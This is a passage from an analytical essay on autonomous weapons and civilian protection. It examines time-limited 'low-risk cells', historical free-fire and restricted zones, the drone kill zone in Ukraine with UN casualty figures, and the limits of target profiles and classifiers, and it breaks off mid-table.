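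The commander next sets how much autonomy is allowed in each cell and when that limit applies. If he opens a low-risk cell from 10:00 to 12:00, the certified drone may find and attack armoured vehicles there by itself. In the hospital's cell, a drone with a higher rating might still be allowed to choose targets, but this one would need direct human control. Technicians load the boundaries and times before launch. The drone can then track its position and the time without a signal that an enemy could jam. It uses inertial navigation, which calculates movement from the drone's own accelerations and turns, and an onboard clock.

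The drone switches to its most restrictive mode at noon, or when it leaves the area it has instructions for, and stays in that mode until someone loads a new designation. This is a clear improvement on a kill box that stays open because nobody has closed it. But Carey does not say what a drone does in the most restrictive mode. If it has to wait for human approval and has no link to an operator, it must abandon its attack, even if it is 200 metres from a tank at noon. An army that dislikes losing drones to jamming will also dislike losing them because a designation has expired, and may well redefine the mode so that a drone can finish an attack it has started.

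On responsibility, Carey argues that every boundary would have an author, a rating, a time stamp and an expiry. After a bad strike, investigators could ask whether the commander had classified the cell correctly, whether the drone's certification was honest and whether opening the cell served a real military need. People could answer these questions, unlike questions about an operator's state of mind during ten seconds at a screen.

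All three answers could still be favourable after a disaster. If the cell was empty at 9:00, the drone had passed fair tests and the enemy's tanks were a serious threat, a family who walked in at 11:00 would have died without anybody breaking a rule. Investigators would catch a careless commander with Carey's records, but they would learn little about a careful one who was unlucky unless they also asked how much risk of such an accident he should have expected.

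### How long a cell stays empty

That can be estimated roughly. The figures here are illustrative, since Carey gives none. Suppose that people enter a certain cell at random, once every 10 hours on average. The chance that at least one person or group enters while it is open for t hours is

P = 1 − e^(−t/10)

For a 2-hour window, this is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18 per cent, and for 24 hours it is 91 per cent. Short windows therefore help a lot, which supports Carey's insistence on an expiry time.

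An army would open more than one cell, though. If a commander opens fifty such cells for 2 hours each, and entries into one do not affect the others, the chance that nobody enters any of them is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. On average, people would enter nine of the fifty. The commander could truthfully say that any single cell would probably stay empty, while being almost certain that people would enter at least one.

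A person who enters a cell will not necessarily be killed. The drone may be at the other end of the cell, or may correctly ignore a farmer because it is looking for tanks. But people in a war do not move at random. They travel in groups and run when shelling starts nearby, so a cell may fill up just when an army wants to use it. The calculation also assumes that the cell was empty to begin with, but a surveillance drone would not have seen a family in a cellar.

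A recent check that a cell is empty is more useful than a careful map. If someone confirms that the cell is empty five minutes before a strike, the chance that anyone has entered since is only 0.8 per cent at the same rate of entry. But if the check finds people there, that information has to reach the attacking drone, and a jammed drone will keep using the map it had at launch.

The third calculation concerns the boundary. Inertial navigation drifts, so a drone may be some distance from where its computer places it. Carey treats this as an ordinary engineering matter, since testers can measure the drift and refuse to certify a drone that is too inaccurate for a given cell. Another way to allow for it is to keep the drone a safe margin m inside the edge of a square cell with sides of length L. The share of the cell that it can use is then

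(1 − 2m/L)²

A 200-metre margin inside each edge shrinks a 1 km square attack zone to 600 metres by 600 metres, or 36 per cent of its area. A 500-metre square would keep only 4 per cent. The margin around a protected place has to extend outwards, so a 1 km square containing a hospital would need a protected block 1.4 km across, nearly twice the area. These margins make it hard to fit small attack zones between villages, but they matter much less in open country, where the zones can be large.

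### Free-fire zones in Vietnam

The United States has loosened the rules of fire inside mapped areas before, on a very large scale. According to Porter's *My Lai Probe Hid Policy That Led to Massacre*, the United States and South Vietnam began marking out "free fire zones" in 1965 and later renamed them "specified strike zones". The Department of the Army (1970) collected the rules for these zones during its inquiry into the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers murdered hundreds of villagers in March 1968.

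Under a January 1968 directive, the South Vietnamese authorities had to approve each strike zone, but artillery crews could then fire at any target in it without an observer watching where the shells landed. Elsewhere, crews could fire on an inhabited village only if an observer controlled the fire and a province or district chief approved it. The villagers were also supposed to get a warning first, unless ground troops were moving through and a warning would endanger their mission. Declaring a strike zone thus removed the observer, the person best placed to notice that there were people in the zone.

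The zones were not always meant to be empty, either. An earlier directive, of October 1966, required planners to exclude populated areas "except those in accepted VC [Viet Cong] bases", so a village could lie inside a strike zone if the communist guerrillas held it. The officers who wrote the directives described a "hapless" rice farmer whose side in the war depended largely on forces beyond his control, and in 1967 they added that people living under the Viet Cong were "not necessarily hostile". Porter reports that the Army's inquiry quoted the requirement to exclude populated areas when it summarised the 1966 rule, but the sentence he cites omits the exception.

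Troops were supposed to warn people by leaflet and loudspeaker whenever possible, unless this would endanger the operation. Crimes of War's *Free Fire Zones* cites Mark Martens, a US Army lawyer, who judged the rules meant to protect villagers "radically ineffective". Soldiers often ignored them, and some villagers could not read the leaflets. Charlie Company's *Free-Fire Zone*, a page by veterans, explains that soldiers assumed anyone who remained was hostile, although commanders still had to obey the law of war. The law would still have protected a farmer who stayed to look after his buffalo, but gunners would have treated him as hostile.

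An army that assumes everyone in an area is an enemy will also count everyone it kills there as an enemy. In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 enemies but captured only 748 weapons. The Army's inspector general later concluded that there may have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. The gap between kills and weapons does not by itself prove that civilians were counted as enemies, because guerrillas did carry off the weapons of their dead. The operation was also not confined to free-fire zones.

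### Igloo White

Across the border in Laos, the Americans used machines to watch a zone that few of their soldiers could enter. The country was officially neutral, but North Vietnam was moving supplies through its jungle on a network of roads known as the Ho Chi Minh Trail. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White*, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, planned a zone where aircraft would lay mines and acoustic sensors would direct bombing. The system began operating in late 1967. It had three parts, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*: sensors that aircraft dropped along the trail, aircraft that relayed the signals, and a surveillance centre that received them.

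People were in the loop, since analysts interpreted the signals and crews dropped the bombs. At night, though, some crews bombed points on a map where sensor data suggested a convoy would be, which came close to letting the sensors select the targets. *The War against Trucks* (Nalty 2005), an official Air Force history, quotes a general who doubted that anyone could prove this method had destroyed a single truck.

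William Sullivan, the ambassador to Laos, regarded the strip along the South Vietnamese border as practically a free-fire zone, except near places where the enemy might be holding prisoners. Many people were in the wider area. By American estimates, as many as 43,000 North Vietnamese and Lao were running, repairing and extending the roads in 1968, and further west were Lao villages. Patrols working for the CIA watched the roads on foot, and teams led by American soldiers entered 327 times that year. Before B-52s bombed one group of depots, Sullivan demanded proof that a nearby camp no longer held prisoners, because an American pilot who later escaped had once been there.

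The Air Force complained about Sullivan's caution. He had divided southern Laos into four zones with different rules, which confused the crews. Approval of a B-52 target could take five to eight days. Some officers called the CIA's patrols more of a hindrance than a help, because aircraft had to hold off whenever a patrol was near a road. In 1968 the Air Force proposed merging some of the zones and simplifying the approvals. There would be the same pressure to simplify Carey's maps, because giving each small cell its own rule would protect some people but hinder others.

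One of the Air Force's rules looks like an early version of his idea. An aircraft flying alone could use radar to bomb only in a free-strike zone. Elsewhere, a second crew normally had to check the aim. The Air Force accepted less checking where it believed mistakes would do less harm.

Nobody could tell how many mistakes there were. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 46,000 trucks in four dry seasons. It claimed over 19,000 of these in 1970–71, before stricter criteria reduced that season's total by 1,500. Yet North Vietnam had acquired fewer than 6,000 trucks a year from 1968 to 1970. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because drivers could repair a damaged truck and lose it again, but they are very far apart. A North Vietnamese general said his side could recognise the aircraft that planted sensors, and Nalty suggests soldiers who found a sensor could fool it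 with a recording of truck noise.

The number of people killed is even less certain, because the jungle hid the bodies. Analysts counted flights, bombs, fires and explosions instead. A zone that nobody can safely enter is attractive for autonomous weapons, but the same danger keeps people from finding the dead. If a commander reports that his drones have caused no known civilian deaths in such a cell, the report is weak evidence that none occurred unless someone searched the area.

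### Guns on the Korean border

The demilitarised zone between North and South Korea is the best example for Carey's argument. It is a strip about 4 kilometres wide, with mines and sensors along its edges, and everyone in the area knows where it is. Apart from two small villages and some soldiers, it has been nearly empty for 70 years.

South Korea has equipped its side with robotic guns, but accounts differ on how independently they operate. Velez-Green writes on the website Lawfare that one model, the SGR-A1, can identify and destroy targets by itself. Ubergizmo (2014), a gadget site, reports that a remote operator controls it. Both may be right, since a gun can have an automatic setting that its owner does not use. StrategyPage (2020) reports that South Korea also tested a later gun, the Super aEgis 2, extensively in autonomous mode, and that the gun's sensors can detect people up to three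 kilometres away. Neither gun is publicly known to have shot anyone on its own.

StrategyPage also reports that most of the people the guards detect are North Koreans trying to escape. A warning usually gets them to identify themselves or turn around. So even in one of the emptiest zones on land, where people have been warned for decades to stay out, the typical intruder is someone a weapon should not shoot. In October 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed unnoticed and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to surrender. A gun set to fire at anyone approaching from the north would have shot at him if it had detected him, and his uniform would have marked him as an enemy soldier.

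Velez-Green defends the SGR-A1 sentry gun by arguing that such weapons can make war less likely in some circumstances. That seems plausible, because a gun that can keep watch around the clock makes a surprise attack harder. But a gun fixed to a border post can be connected to its operator by cable, so jamming is no reason to let it fire without human approval. In a real invasion, artillery might cut the cable, and there would be far more targets than guards. An automatic mode would make sense then, but it would make very little sense when one man approaches the post at night.

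### Restricted areas in Gaza

The restricted land along the fence between Israel and Gaza was close to where people lived and worked. In May 2009 the Israeli military dropped leaflets telling residents to stay at least 300 metres from the fence. The United Nations humanitarian office and the World Food Programme reported in 2010 that in practice the danger extended 1,000 to 1,500 metres from the fence in places, and that Israel had not told residents the exact limits. The restricted land included about a third of Gaza's farmland, so farmers kept going in. By the two agencies' count, soldiers had killed 22 civilians and injured 146 there since January 2009.

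During the war that began in October 2023, the Israeli military published a map dividing Gaza into more than 600 numbered blocks and dropped leaflets with a code that opened the map on a phone. The map was meant to tell civilians which places to leave, and numbered blocks are clearer than an order to go south. But the UN humanitarian office pointed out that many residents had no electricity or phone signal.

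In December 2024 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz published accounts by soldiers who had served near the Netzarim corridor, a strip the army had cleared across the middle of Gaza. They described a line beyond which troops shot anyone who appeared. One officer said that of some 200 militants the army had announced killing, only ten were confirmed members of Hamas. Haaretz did not name the soldiers, and the army replied that it attacks only military targets. If the officer was right, the army counted people as militants because of where they were killed, much as in the Vietnam War.

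After the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli troops withdrew behind another line, shown in yellow on maps. A week later, Israeli fire hit a vehicle in Gaza City and killed 11 members of one family, according to Gaza's civil defence agency. The Israeli military said the vehicle had crossed the line. In the following days, it began to mark the line on the ground with yellow concrete blocks. All these cases show that drivers may not know where a line on a military map runs if they cannot see it on the ground. They are not evidence about machine errors, because soldiers made the decisions.

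### Who keeps their protection

Declaring an area empty changes a commander's instructions to his forces, but it does not remove any civilians who are there. An attacker owes civilians certain precautions, including a warning. Those who stay, whether they are ill, refuse to leave or are minding a shop, are still civilians and keep their protection unless they take a direct part in the fighting. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

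Carey doesn't dispute any of this. He writes that distinction and proportionality largely depend on the surroundings, which is why he thinks a judgement about a cell can help meet these legal requirements. He concedes that keeping the designations right as the battle moves is "the real work", and that there will always be a trade-off between civilian risk and military effectiveness. He adds that certification will never be perfect or guarantee safety.

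His definition of a low-risk cell mentions civilians and friendly forces, but not enemies who are wounded or surrendering. These enemies are harder to rule out than civilians, because the attack itself produces them. Suppose a drone hits an armoured vehicle at 10:15 and two of its crew crawl out with burns. The cell still meets the definition, as it did at 10:00, but it now contains two people whom nobody may attack. Medics may soon arrive, perhaps in an armoured ambulance. A second drone would have the same map and permission to attack until noon.

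A commander could close each cell after the first strike until someone has looked at it. This would be sensible, but it requires a link to every drone still flying there. Allowing drones to attack only vehicles also helps, since a man on foot with his hands up would not fit the target profile. But it would not protect a tank crew who had stopped and were waving a cloth from the hatch to surrender.

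People miss such signals as well. In December 2023 Israeli soldiers in Gaza City shot dead three Israeli hostages who had taken off their shirts and were carrying a white cloth. The army found that this broke its rules of engagement. The soldiers believed the area contained only enemies, so having a human in the loop does not prevent people from being judged by the zone they are in. But the soldiers had seen the men, and better orders might have saved the hostages, whereas a drone that recognises only vehicles could not follow such orders.

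### Are zones better than approvals made in seconds?

Carey replies that the alternative is worse. An operator who approves machine-generated targets in seconds is, in his words, "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". He argues that a safeguard which works only in ideal conditions is worse than none, because it makes people believe that someone is deciding. In his view, a commander who spends half an hour on one cell, with recent pictures and a list of the families who have refused to leave, is making a real decision.

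Carey is right that spending half an hour on a map cell probably protects more people than spending 20 seconds on each target, as journalists have reported from Gaza. But an army often has more than these two choices. It can use a fibre-optic drone, as he notes, look again before it strikes, or leave the target alone. He doesn't claim that human approval never works, and his argument gives no reason to drop it where the communication link is good and the target will still be there tomorrow. The two safeguards can also be combined, with a map limiting where a drone may go and a person approving the strike whenever she can be reached.

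The time advantage may also be smaller than it looks. Carey cites an estimate that the drone-covered belt in Ukraine is about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front. At that depth, one side of a 20-kilometre stretch contains 500 cells of one square kilometre. If each designation lasts two hours, one officer would have to renew 250 an hour, with about 14 seconds for each. Carey expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells and would welcome maps drafted by software, as long as people make the final designations. At 14 seconds a cell, though, the officer would have little time to check the machine's map before approving it, much like the operator who approves its targets.

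Carey anticipates this difficulty and suggests choosing cells of a size that people can review properly. With squares 5 kilometres across, the same stretch has only 20 cells, and the officer gets six minutes for each. The margin for navigation error also takes up a smaller share of each cell, leaving 85 per cent of its area. But the cell's perimeter is five times as long. If people cross each kilometre of it as often as before, someone enters once every two hours on average, and the chance of an entry during a two-hour window rises from 18 to 63 per cent.

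## The drone-covered front line in Ukraine and the civilians in it

Soldiers use the term "kill zone" for the belt that Carey wants to divide into cells. It runs along the front in Ukraine, and drones can strike almost anything that moves inside it. Civilians remain there despite the danger.

### How the kill zone grew

Ukraine entered the war with very little air power and used drones to make up for it, as Schmidt explained at the Milken Institute in 2025. *Deadly Drones* (2025), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, reports that Ukraine's defence ministry bought thousands of FPV ("first-person view") drones in 2023 and 1.5 million in 2024, and that Ukrainian factories could make 4.5 million by 2025. A pilot steers these small aircraft by watching live video from an onboard camera. Russia built its own, and Schmidt says it adopts most Ukrainian innovations within six weeks.

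An attack often involves two kinds of drone. One with a good camera circles for up to 12 hours, looking for movement. When its crew sees a truck, they pass the location to a pilot, who sends a cheaper drone to drop a grenade on the truck or fly into it. Schmidt quotes a rule from the front that anyone who sees a drone overhead will be dead in three minutes. Strike drones can exceed 100 kilometres per hour, and at that speed one covers 5 kilometres in three minutes. It takes 12 minutes to reach a road 20 kilometres away, and by then the truck may have moved and the pilot would have to find it again.

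Soldiers have adapted by hardly moving. According to Schmidt, armoured vehicles come out for about ten minutes at a time, when it is too dark for ordinary cameras but thermal cameras do not yet work well. Both armies jam radio links, and engineers have responded with fibre-optic cables, networks that are harder to jam, and software that completes an attack without the pilot. All three make the front line more dangerous to cross, but only the software takes a decision away from the pilot.

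Estimates of the belt's depth have grown, although they do not all measure the same thing. In May 2025 Schmidt estimated that the no-man's-land between the armies was roughly 10 kilometres wide and said drones from both sides were flying well beyond it. At about the same time, the UN monitors wrote that drones were reaching some 30 kilometres from the front, up from 10 a year earlier. In August 2026 Carey, writing for the Lieber Institute, cited a Ukrainian commander who put the depth at 25 kilometres on each side and considers movement there close to suicidal. Carey also cited assessments that the belt was 15 to 20 kilometres deep and widening, but did not say whether that depth covered one side of the front or both.

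A drone with a range of 30 kilometres can reach 25 kilometres beyond the front if its pilot is 5 kilometres behind it, but only 15 if the pilot is 15 kilometres behind. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from how close to the front pilots are willing to work. The belt also has no sharp edge, since drones become scarcer with distance. If the commander's figure is right, by the second half of 2026 there were 5,000 square kilometres of dangerous ground for every 100 kilometres of front. That is about twice the area of Luxembourg, and far too much land to contain only soldiers.

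### Who steers the drones

The drones in this belt differ in how much a person controls them. With remote piloting, a person steers the drone until it explodes. With terminal guidance, software takes over the steering once the pilot has marked a target. With independent target selection, software also chooses the target.

In spring 2025 remote piloting was the norm. The UN monitors found that most short-range drones carried a live camera, though a few had none and followed a programmed route by satellite navigation. Schmidt admitted that he had advised Ukrainians to build drones that would find and hit targets by themselves, and that this had not been good enough. The people launching the drones wanted to see what they were doing, and someone had to redirect the drone when a target moved during the flight. Ukraine also gives its units points for what they destroy, and they need video to prove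 it. Schmidt called automation "the next phase of the war" and expected it within the year.

By August 2026 part of that had happened. Carey writes that under jamming, the operator's role often ends when the drone locks on, hundreds of metres from impact. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers the last 300 metres in about 11 seconds. Carey gives no figure for how often this happens, and he describes fully autonomous attacks as the direction Ukraine says it is heading. The best-documented case of software choosing a target in this war is still the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

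In the kill zone, people mostly kill by remote control, with software increasingly taking over at the end of an attack. It may later become the battle of autonomous machines that some writers already describe.

### Attacks with robots and no infantry

Ukraine has also tried what Schmidt recommends, sending machines forward and keeping its soldiers back. In December 2024 its Khartiia brigade said it had used only ground robots and drones to attack Russian positions near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv. Some of the robots carried machine guns, and others laid or cleared mines. Ukrainian soldiers operated the robots from a distance.

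In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade published video of Russian soldiers surrendering to its machines. The brigade said drones and a robot loaded with explosives had struck the soldiers' dugout. When a second robot approached, the men held up a piece of cardboard with a message that they wanted to give up, and a drone led them to Ukrainian lines.

Both accounts come from the brigades that carried out the operations, and armies advertise their successes. They are still good evidence that robots can attack without infantry beside them, and such attacks probably save Ukrainian lives. But people were under attack both times. The Russians with the cardboard survived because someone watching the video read their message. A robot with "occupied dugout" as its target profile and no link to an operator would not have responded to it.

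### Who still lives and travels there

Oleshky is a town on the Russian-held bank of the river Dnipro, opposite the Ukrainian-held city of Kherson. An estimated 2,000 civilians were still there when a local truce began on 27 October 2026, according to Associated Press' *Civilians in Ukraine's Kherson prepare for the return of war* (2026). They could leave for either side's territory or stay and receive food and medicine. Libnanews' *Kherson* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that nearly 800 left, a count given by Melania Trump, who helped broker the truce. If both figures are right, about 1,200 people chose to stay in a besieged town despite being offered a safe way out. Officials withheld the exact number to protect those who remained.

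Across the river, a theatre in Kherson still performs in a basement every weekend. About 100 of its 120 staff work in the city, and none has evacuated. Alla Vasylenko, who makes the costumes, told the Associated Press that she has ten dogs and the journey alone would cost her 30,000 to 50,000 hryvnias, which is a lot of money for her. Oleksandr Knyha, who runs the theatre, comes from Oleshky and stays partly because he hopes to go home.

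Older people are the least likely to leave. People over 60 make up a quarter of Ukraine's population but 34 per cent of the civilians killed or injured by short-range drones up to April 2025. The Kyiv Independent reports that half of the civilians killed in front-line regions in March 2026 were elderly. Children were under 2 per cent of the drone casualties, which the UN monitors attribute partly to compulsory evacuation of families with children. Evacuation can keep some civilians away from the fighting, but it requires orders, transport and somewhere to go, and it works best for people the authorities can compel to leave.

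Civilians who stay in the belt need bread, medicine and electricity, so lorry drivers, paramedics and repair crews have to come in. A soldier in the kill zone can stay underground for days while others bring him food, but anyone bringing food to a village has to use the road. Other civilians commute. On the morning of 23 April 2025, a drone hit a bus taking workers to a mining plant in Marhanets, killing ten people and injuring 57. In October 2024, a drone injured three villagers from Kharkiv region who had already evacuated and were driving back for their belongings.

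### What the UN monitors count

The monitors visit the places attacked, interview survivors, witnesses, medical staff and officials, and check videos against known locations. They count only casualties they have verified, so their totals are minimums. The category "short-range drones" excludes the large drones that fly hundreds of kilometres to hit cities.

The figures for the first 38 months of the war come from *Deadly Drones*. Dengi.ua's *Drone and Missile Attacks* (2026) relays the UN total for the first half of 2026, and *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), breaks down the June figures by weapon. The July figures come from Meduza (2026). The October figures, the latest available by early December, come from the Bulgarian report *Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026).

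| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Injured | Killed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to April 2025 | 395 | 2,635 | about 10 |
| January to June 2026 | 418 | 2,437 | about 70 |
| June 2026 | 89 | 588 | 89 |
| July 2026 | 111 | 710 | 111 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 | 68 |

Short-range drones killed more civilians in six months of 2026 than in the first three years of the war. July was the worst month so far. October's toll was much lower than July's but about the same as the monthly average for the first half of the year, so it is too early to call it a decline. The monitors think the Oleshky truce may partly explain a lower toll in Kherson region, but it covered only the last five days of October. Autumn cloud may also have helped, since drones fly best in clear weather.

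The change in danger to each person is harder to determine. Local officials near Kherson report that much of the population has gone, so the same number of deaths would mean a higher risk for each person who remains. But drones can also reach towns that were out of range in 2023, which exposes more people to attack.

The figures are weakest for the land Russia occupies. Up to April 2025 the monitors had verified 61 deaths and 282 injuries from short-range drones there, 11 per cent of all the casualties they counted. The cases they reviewed included attacks on buses and cars with no sign of military use. In October 2026 they verified 12 civilian deaths in occupied territory from all weapons, while Russian officials reported at least 90. The monitors cannot enter the area, and they warn that the true number is probably much higher than the verified one, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN: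 civilian casualty toll in Ukraine remains at record high* (2026). The totals therefore do not allow a fair comparison of the two armies' conduct, but they do show that a strip of land can be deadly to soldiers and still have civilians in it.

### Kherson

More than half of the casualties up to April 2025 were in Kherson region. Kherson city is on the Ukrainian-held right bank of the Dnipro, and Russian drone pilots operate from the left bank. The UN-appointed Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine investigated their attacks in *They are hunting us* (2025). It interviewed 91 people from the area, examined over 300 published videos and worked out where 124 of them had been filmed.

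The commission concluded that Russian forces had been systematically attacking civilians since July 2024 in Kherson and 16 other places along more than 100 kilometres of river. It found that these attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. In the cases it investigated, the victims were visibly civilian and there were no soldiers or military equipment nearby. Most attacks happened in daylight, and the videos show that the pilots had a clear view. One man told the UN monitors that he got out of his car when he noticed a drone following it, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands, but the pilot dropped a munition on him.

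Russian channels on the messaging app Telegram published these videos along with threats. Some posted a map with about 45 square kilometres coloured red and warned that any movement in this "red zone" was a target. As in the American strike zones in Vietnam, a person's presence in the area became a reason to attack them. But the channels told civilians to leave, a warning many people in Vietnam never got, and the drones also hit people outside the red zone.

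The UN monitors are more cautious than the commission about who was responsible. They call the pattern of attacks "consistent with a policy" of hitting any person or vehicle in certain areas, but could not establish who ran the channels. The commission argues that the videos could only have come from the drones' feeds, which links the channels to the units that flew them. That inference seems reasonable, especially since one channel posted almost every day for months.

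By October 2025 the commission had found similar attacks along 300 kilometres of the river. In September it had said that the attacks "may amount" to forcible transfer, the crime of driving people from their homes. Its report to the General Assembly a month later went further and treated them as part of a coordinated effort to drive people out (Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, 2025). *Russian drone strikes in Ukraine are war crimes, UN commission says* (Fletcher, 2025) reports that the panel had by then used 500 videos and 226 interviews. Russia denies deliberately targeting civilians. It does not recognise the commission and has not answered its questions. The commission could reach no conclusion on Russian allegations about Ukrainian drones.

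Some of the pilots may have mistaken civilians for soldiers. The monitors saw footage of uniformed men on the Ukrainian side using unmarked cars, and report that Russian soldiers have also used civilian cars and clothes. Two-thirds of the civilians hit by drones were men, compared with 50 to 55 per cent for other weapons in Kherson region, which may mean that pilots took men for soldiers. The difference may also arise because men spend more time on the roads, while shells hit people at home as well. But confusion about cars does not explain an attack on a marked ambulance, or a second munition dropped on a couple in their sixties who were lying wounded in their hayfield.

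A video can show what the pilot saw during a particular attack, which is the evidence needed to establish intent. The videos cannot be used to estimate what share of all drone attacks hit civilians, because the channels chose which footage to publish.

### Schmidt's claim and the comparison with artillery

When Schmidt spoke to Gardels of "minimal collateral damage", he was describing only engagements he had seen, and he may well be right about those. He works with Ukraine and presumably watched Ukrainian crews, who knew they had a visitor, whereas the Kherson findings are about Russian crews on the other bank. Collateral damage means harm to bystanders, so the term excludes harm to the man with the grey hair, who was the target. It may also exclude the harm done when a pilot dropped a grenade through the ventilation hatch of a bus, which the monitors saw in one video.

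Schmidt's stronger point is that artillery flattening a city block is far worse than a $500 drone going through one window. For a single attack on a sniper in a block of flats, he is surely right, because the neighbours are much more likely to survive the drone.

The monthly totals do not contradict him, even though short-range drones killed or injured 677 civilians near the front in June 2026, and artillery and rocket launchers 198. If Russian forces made more than 3.4 times as many drone attacks as artillery attacks, each drone attack did less harm on average. One regional governor counted about 3,300 drone attacks on Kherson region in the thirty days to 13 August 2024, with seven people killed and 112 injured, or one casualty for every 28 attacks. Most of those attacks therefore hurt no civilians. Without a similar figure for shells in the same places, nobody can say which weapon did less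 harm to civilians per attack. A useful comparison would also count the losses of soldiers and equipment that each weapon caused.

Averages like these also don't show that a drone pilot can follow one cyclist down a street, which a gun crew shelling it cannot do. In the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026), Danielle Bell, who heads the mission, says that people from front-line villages describe feeling "hunted" while shopping or walking their dogs. Precision reduces the harm done by a pilot who wants to spare civilians, but it also makes it easier for a pilot who wants to kill them to do so.

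### What human pilots can and cannot tell us about machines

The Kherson pilots had most of what an operator needs for real control. They had live video and could break off an attack, and some followed their victims long enough to think about what they were doing. They had much better information than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. A person in the loop therefore does not guarantee restraint, even with good information, because restraint also depends on what that person wants and what commanders order or tolerate.

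Civilian deaths caused by human pilots don't show whether software would do better or worse. A drone that could reliably recognise ambulances and was programmed not to attack them would have spared some of these victims. But a force that treats any movement as a target could give software the same instruction, and the software would attack an old man with his hands up where a human pilot might hesitate. Comparing them would require records of attacks in which software chose the target, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia is a single case.

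Such records may be hard to get. The commission could prove intent because pilots had watched their victims on video and somebody published the recordings. If jamming cuts a drone's link and the drone then picks its own target, it sends back no video, so investigators would have to rely on wreckage and witnesses.

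## Telling military targets from civilians in inhabited places

A commander who cannot find empty ground or keep it empty can still limit what a weapon may attack. A drone that attacks only tanks could in principle fly over a village without harming anyone. In practice, that depends on how it recognises a tank and who is near one.

### How a target profile works

Some target profiles need only one kind of sensor reading. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, detects radar signals and dives at the source when a signal matches one in its library of enemy radars. Hardly any civilian equipment gives off the same signal as an air-defence radar, so the Harpy is unlikely to attack a car by mistake. But the radar's crew may be a few metres from the antenna, and the profile contains no information about them.

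Recognising a tank in a camera image takes more work. Engineers collect thousands of pictures of tanks, lorries, tractors and cars, people label them, and a training program adjusts a neural network until its output mostly matches the labels. In flight, the network gives each object a score, for example between 0 and 1, and the drone attacks if the score is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the drone might fail to attack a tank half hidden under branches. With a threshold of 0.6, it would attack that tank, and perhaps a combine harvester as well. Whoever sets the threshold has to decide how much risk to civilian vehicles to accept in order to hit more tanks, and that person may be an engineer working months before the battle.

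A target profile that suits one war may not suit the next. Britain developed the Brimstone missile to destroy columns of Soviet tanks. After launch, a radar in its nose searches for armoured vehicles without further human help. In Afghanistan the radar worked as well as before, but the Taliban had hardly any armoured vehicles. Because of this, and because British rules required a person to pick out each target, the manufacturer added a laser mode that let the aircrew do so.

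### Letting machines attack only machines

In 2006 John Canning, a US Navy engineer, suggested that armed robots should attack the enemy's weapons and leave the people who use them to human soldiers. The ICRC's limit on targets to objects that are military by nature closely resembles his idea. Such a limit is attractive because the weapon does not have to assess what a person is doing or intends to do. Tanks have no ordinary civilian use, so correctly recognising one settles much of the question of whether the target is military or civilian.

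The claim that AI-enabled warfare can be kept apart from people is strongest when the target has nobody in it. Even Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who wants states to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, leaves out of that prohibition defensive weapons that respond to an unambiguous signal from an uninhabited device that poses an imminent threat. The Signal summarizes her as drawing a sharp distinction between obvious military targets, such as tanks, and people in crowded urban scenes.

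| Object in the profile | Who may be inside | Who may be close by | What may look like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack drone in flight | Nobody | People under the falling wreckage | A survey or delivery drone |
| Air-defence radar | Its crew, often in a cabin nearby | Residents of the building next to it | A decoy transmitter |
| Tank | Three or four soldiers, who may be wounded or surrendering | Residents of the street | A dummy, or a captured tank |
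| Pickup truck with a gun | Fighters, perhaps with a civilian driver | Other traffic | A pickup carrying pipes |

Canning's distinction between weapons and their users doesn't work for a tank, because its crew is inside. Limiting targets to military objects therefore protects soldiers only when their weapons are uncrewed.

Even a target profile that identifies tanks perfectly contains no information about the people nearby. It will match a tank outside a block of flats however many people are inside, and that number may change between midday and midnight. If a tank commander learns that enemy drones attack tanks in fields but hold off near houses, he also has a reason to park near houses. The law forbids him to use civilians as a shield, but armies often shelter in towns anyway.

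### Pickup trucks, captured tanks and decoys

Armed groups in Libya, Chad and Syria have fought from ordinary pickups with machine guns bolted to the back. Such a truck is military because of its use, not its nature, so a strict version of the rule would leave it out of the target profile. An army fighting a militia would then have almost nothing for its autonomous weapons to attack. It would want to add "pickup with a gun" to the profile, but from above, a drill or a length of pipe can look like a gun barrel. The strict rule is therefore harder to follow against fighters who live among civilians than against an enemy with tanks, even though people need the rule most when fighters live among them.

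Captured vehicles are a problem even when a classifier identifies the model correctly, because the model doesn't show who is using the vehicle. Russia and Ukraine began the war with many of the same Soviet-designed tanks, and each has captured and reused the other's. Soldiers paint letters and crosses on their tanks to identify them, but mud can cover the markings and the enemy can copy them. In the first weeks of the invasion, Ukrainian farmers used tractors to tow away abandoned Russian vehicles. A drone searching for moving Russian armour would have matched such a vehicle to its target while a farmer was a few metres in front of it.

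Decoys are built to match the enemy's target profile. In August 2022 The Washington Post reported that Ukrainian wooden replicas of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Using such decoys to protect real launchers is lawful, and it worked because the replicas looked real to Russian drones. But people living next to a replica are in as much danger as people living next to a real launcher. An army can also disguise a real launcher as a lorry. If that becomes common, the enemy has a reason to add lorries to its profile.

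### Why the same classifier can be right or wrong half the time

Suppose a classifier finds 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. These figures are invented, but a classifier that achieved them would seem accurate. In a town with 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, it would flag 19 of the military vehicles and about 20 of the civilian ones, so about half of the vehicles it flags would be civilian.

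Now suppose most residents leave and only 20 civilian vehicles remain. The classifier still flags 19 military vehicles, but on average it flags less than one civilian vehicle.

| | Ordinary day | After most residents leave |
|---|---|---|
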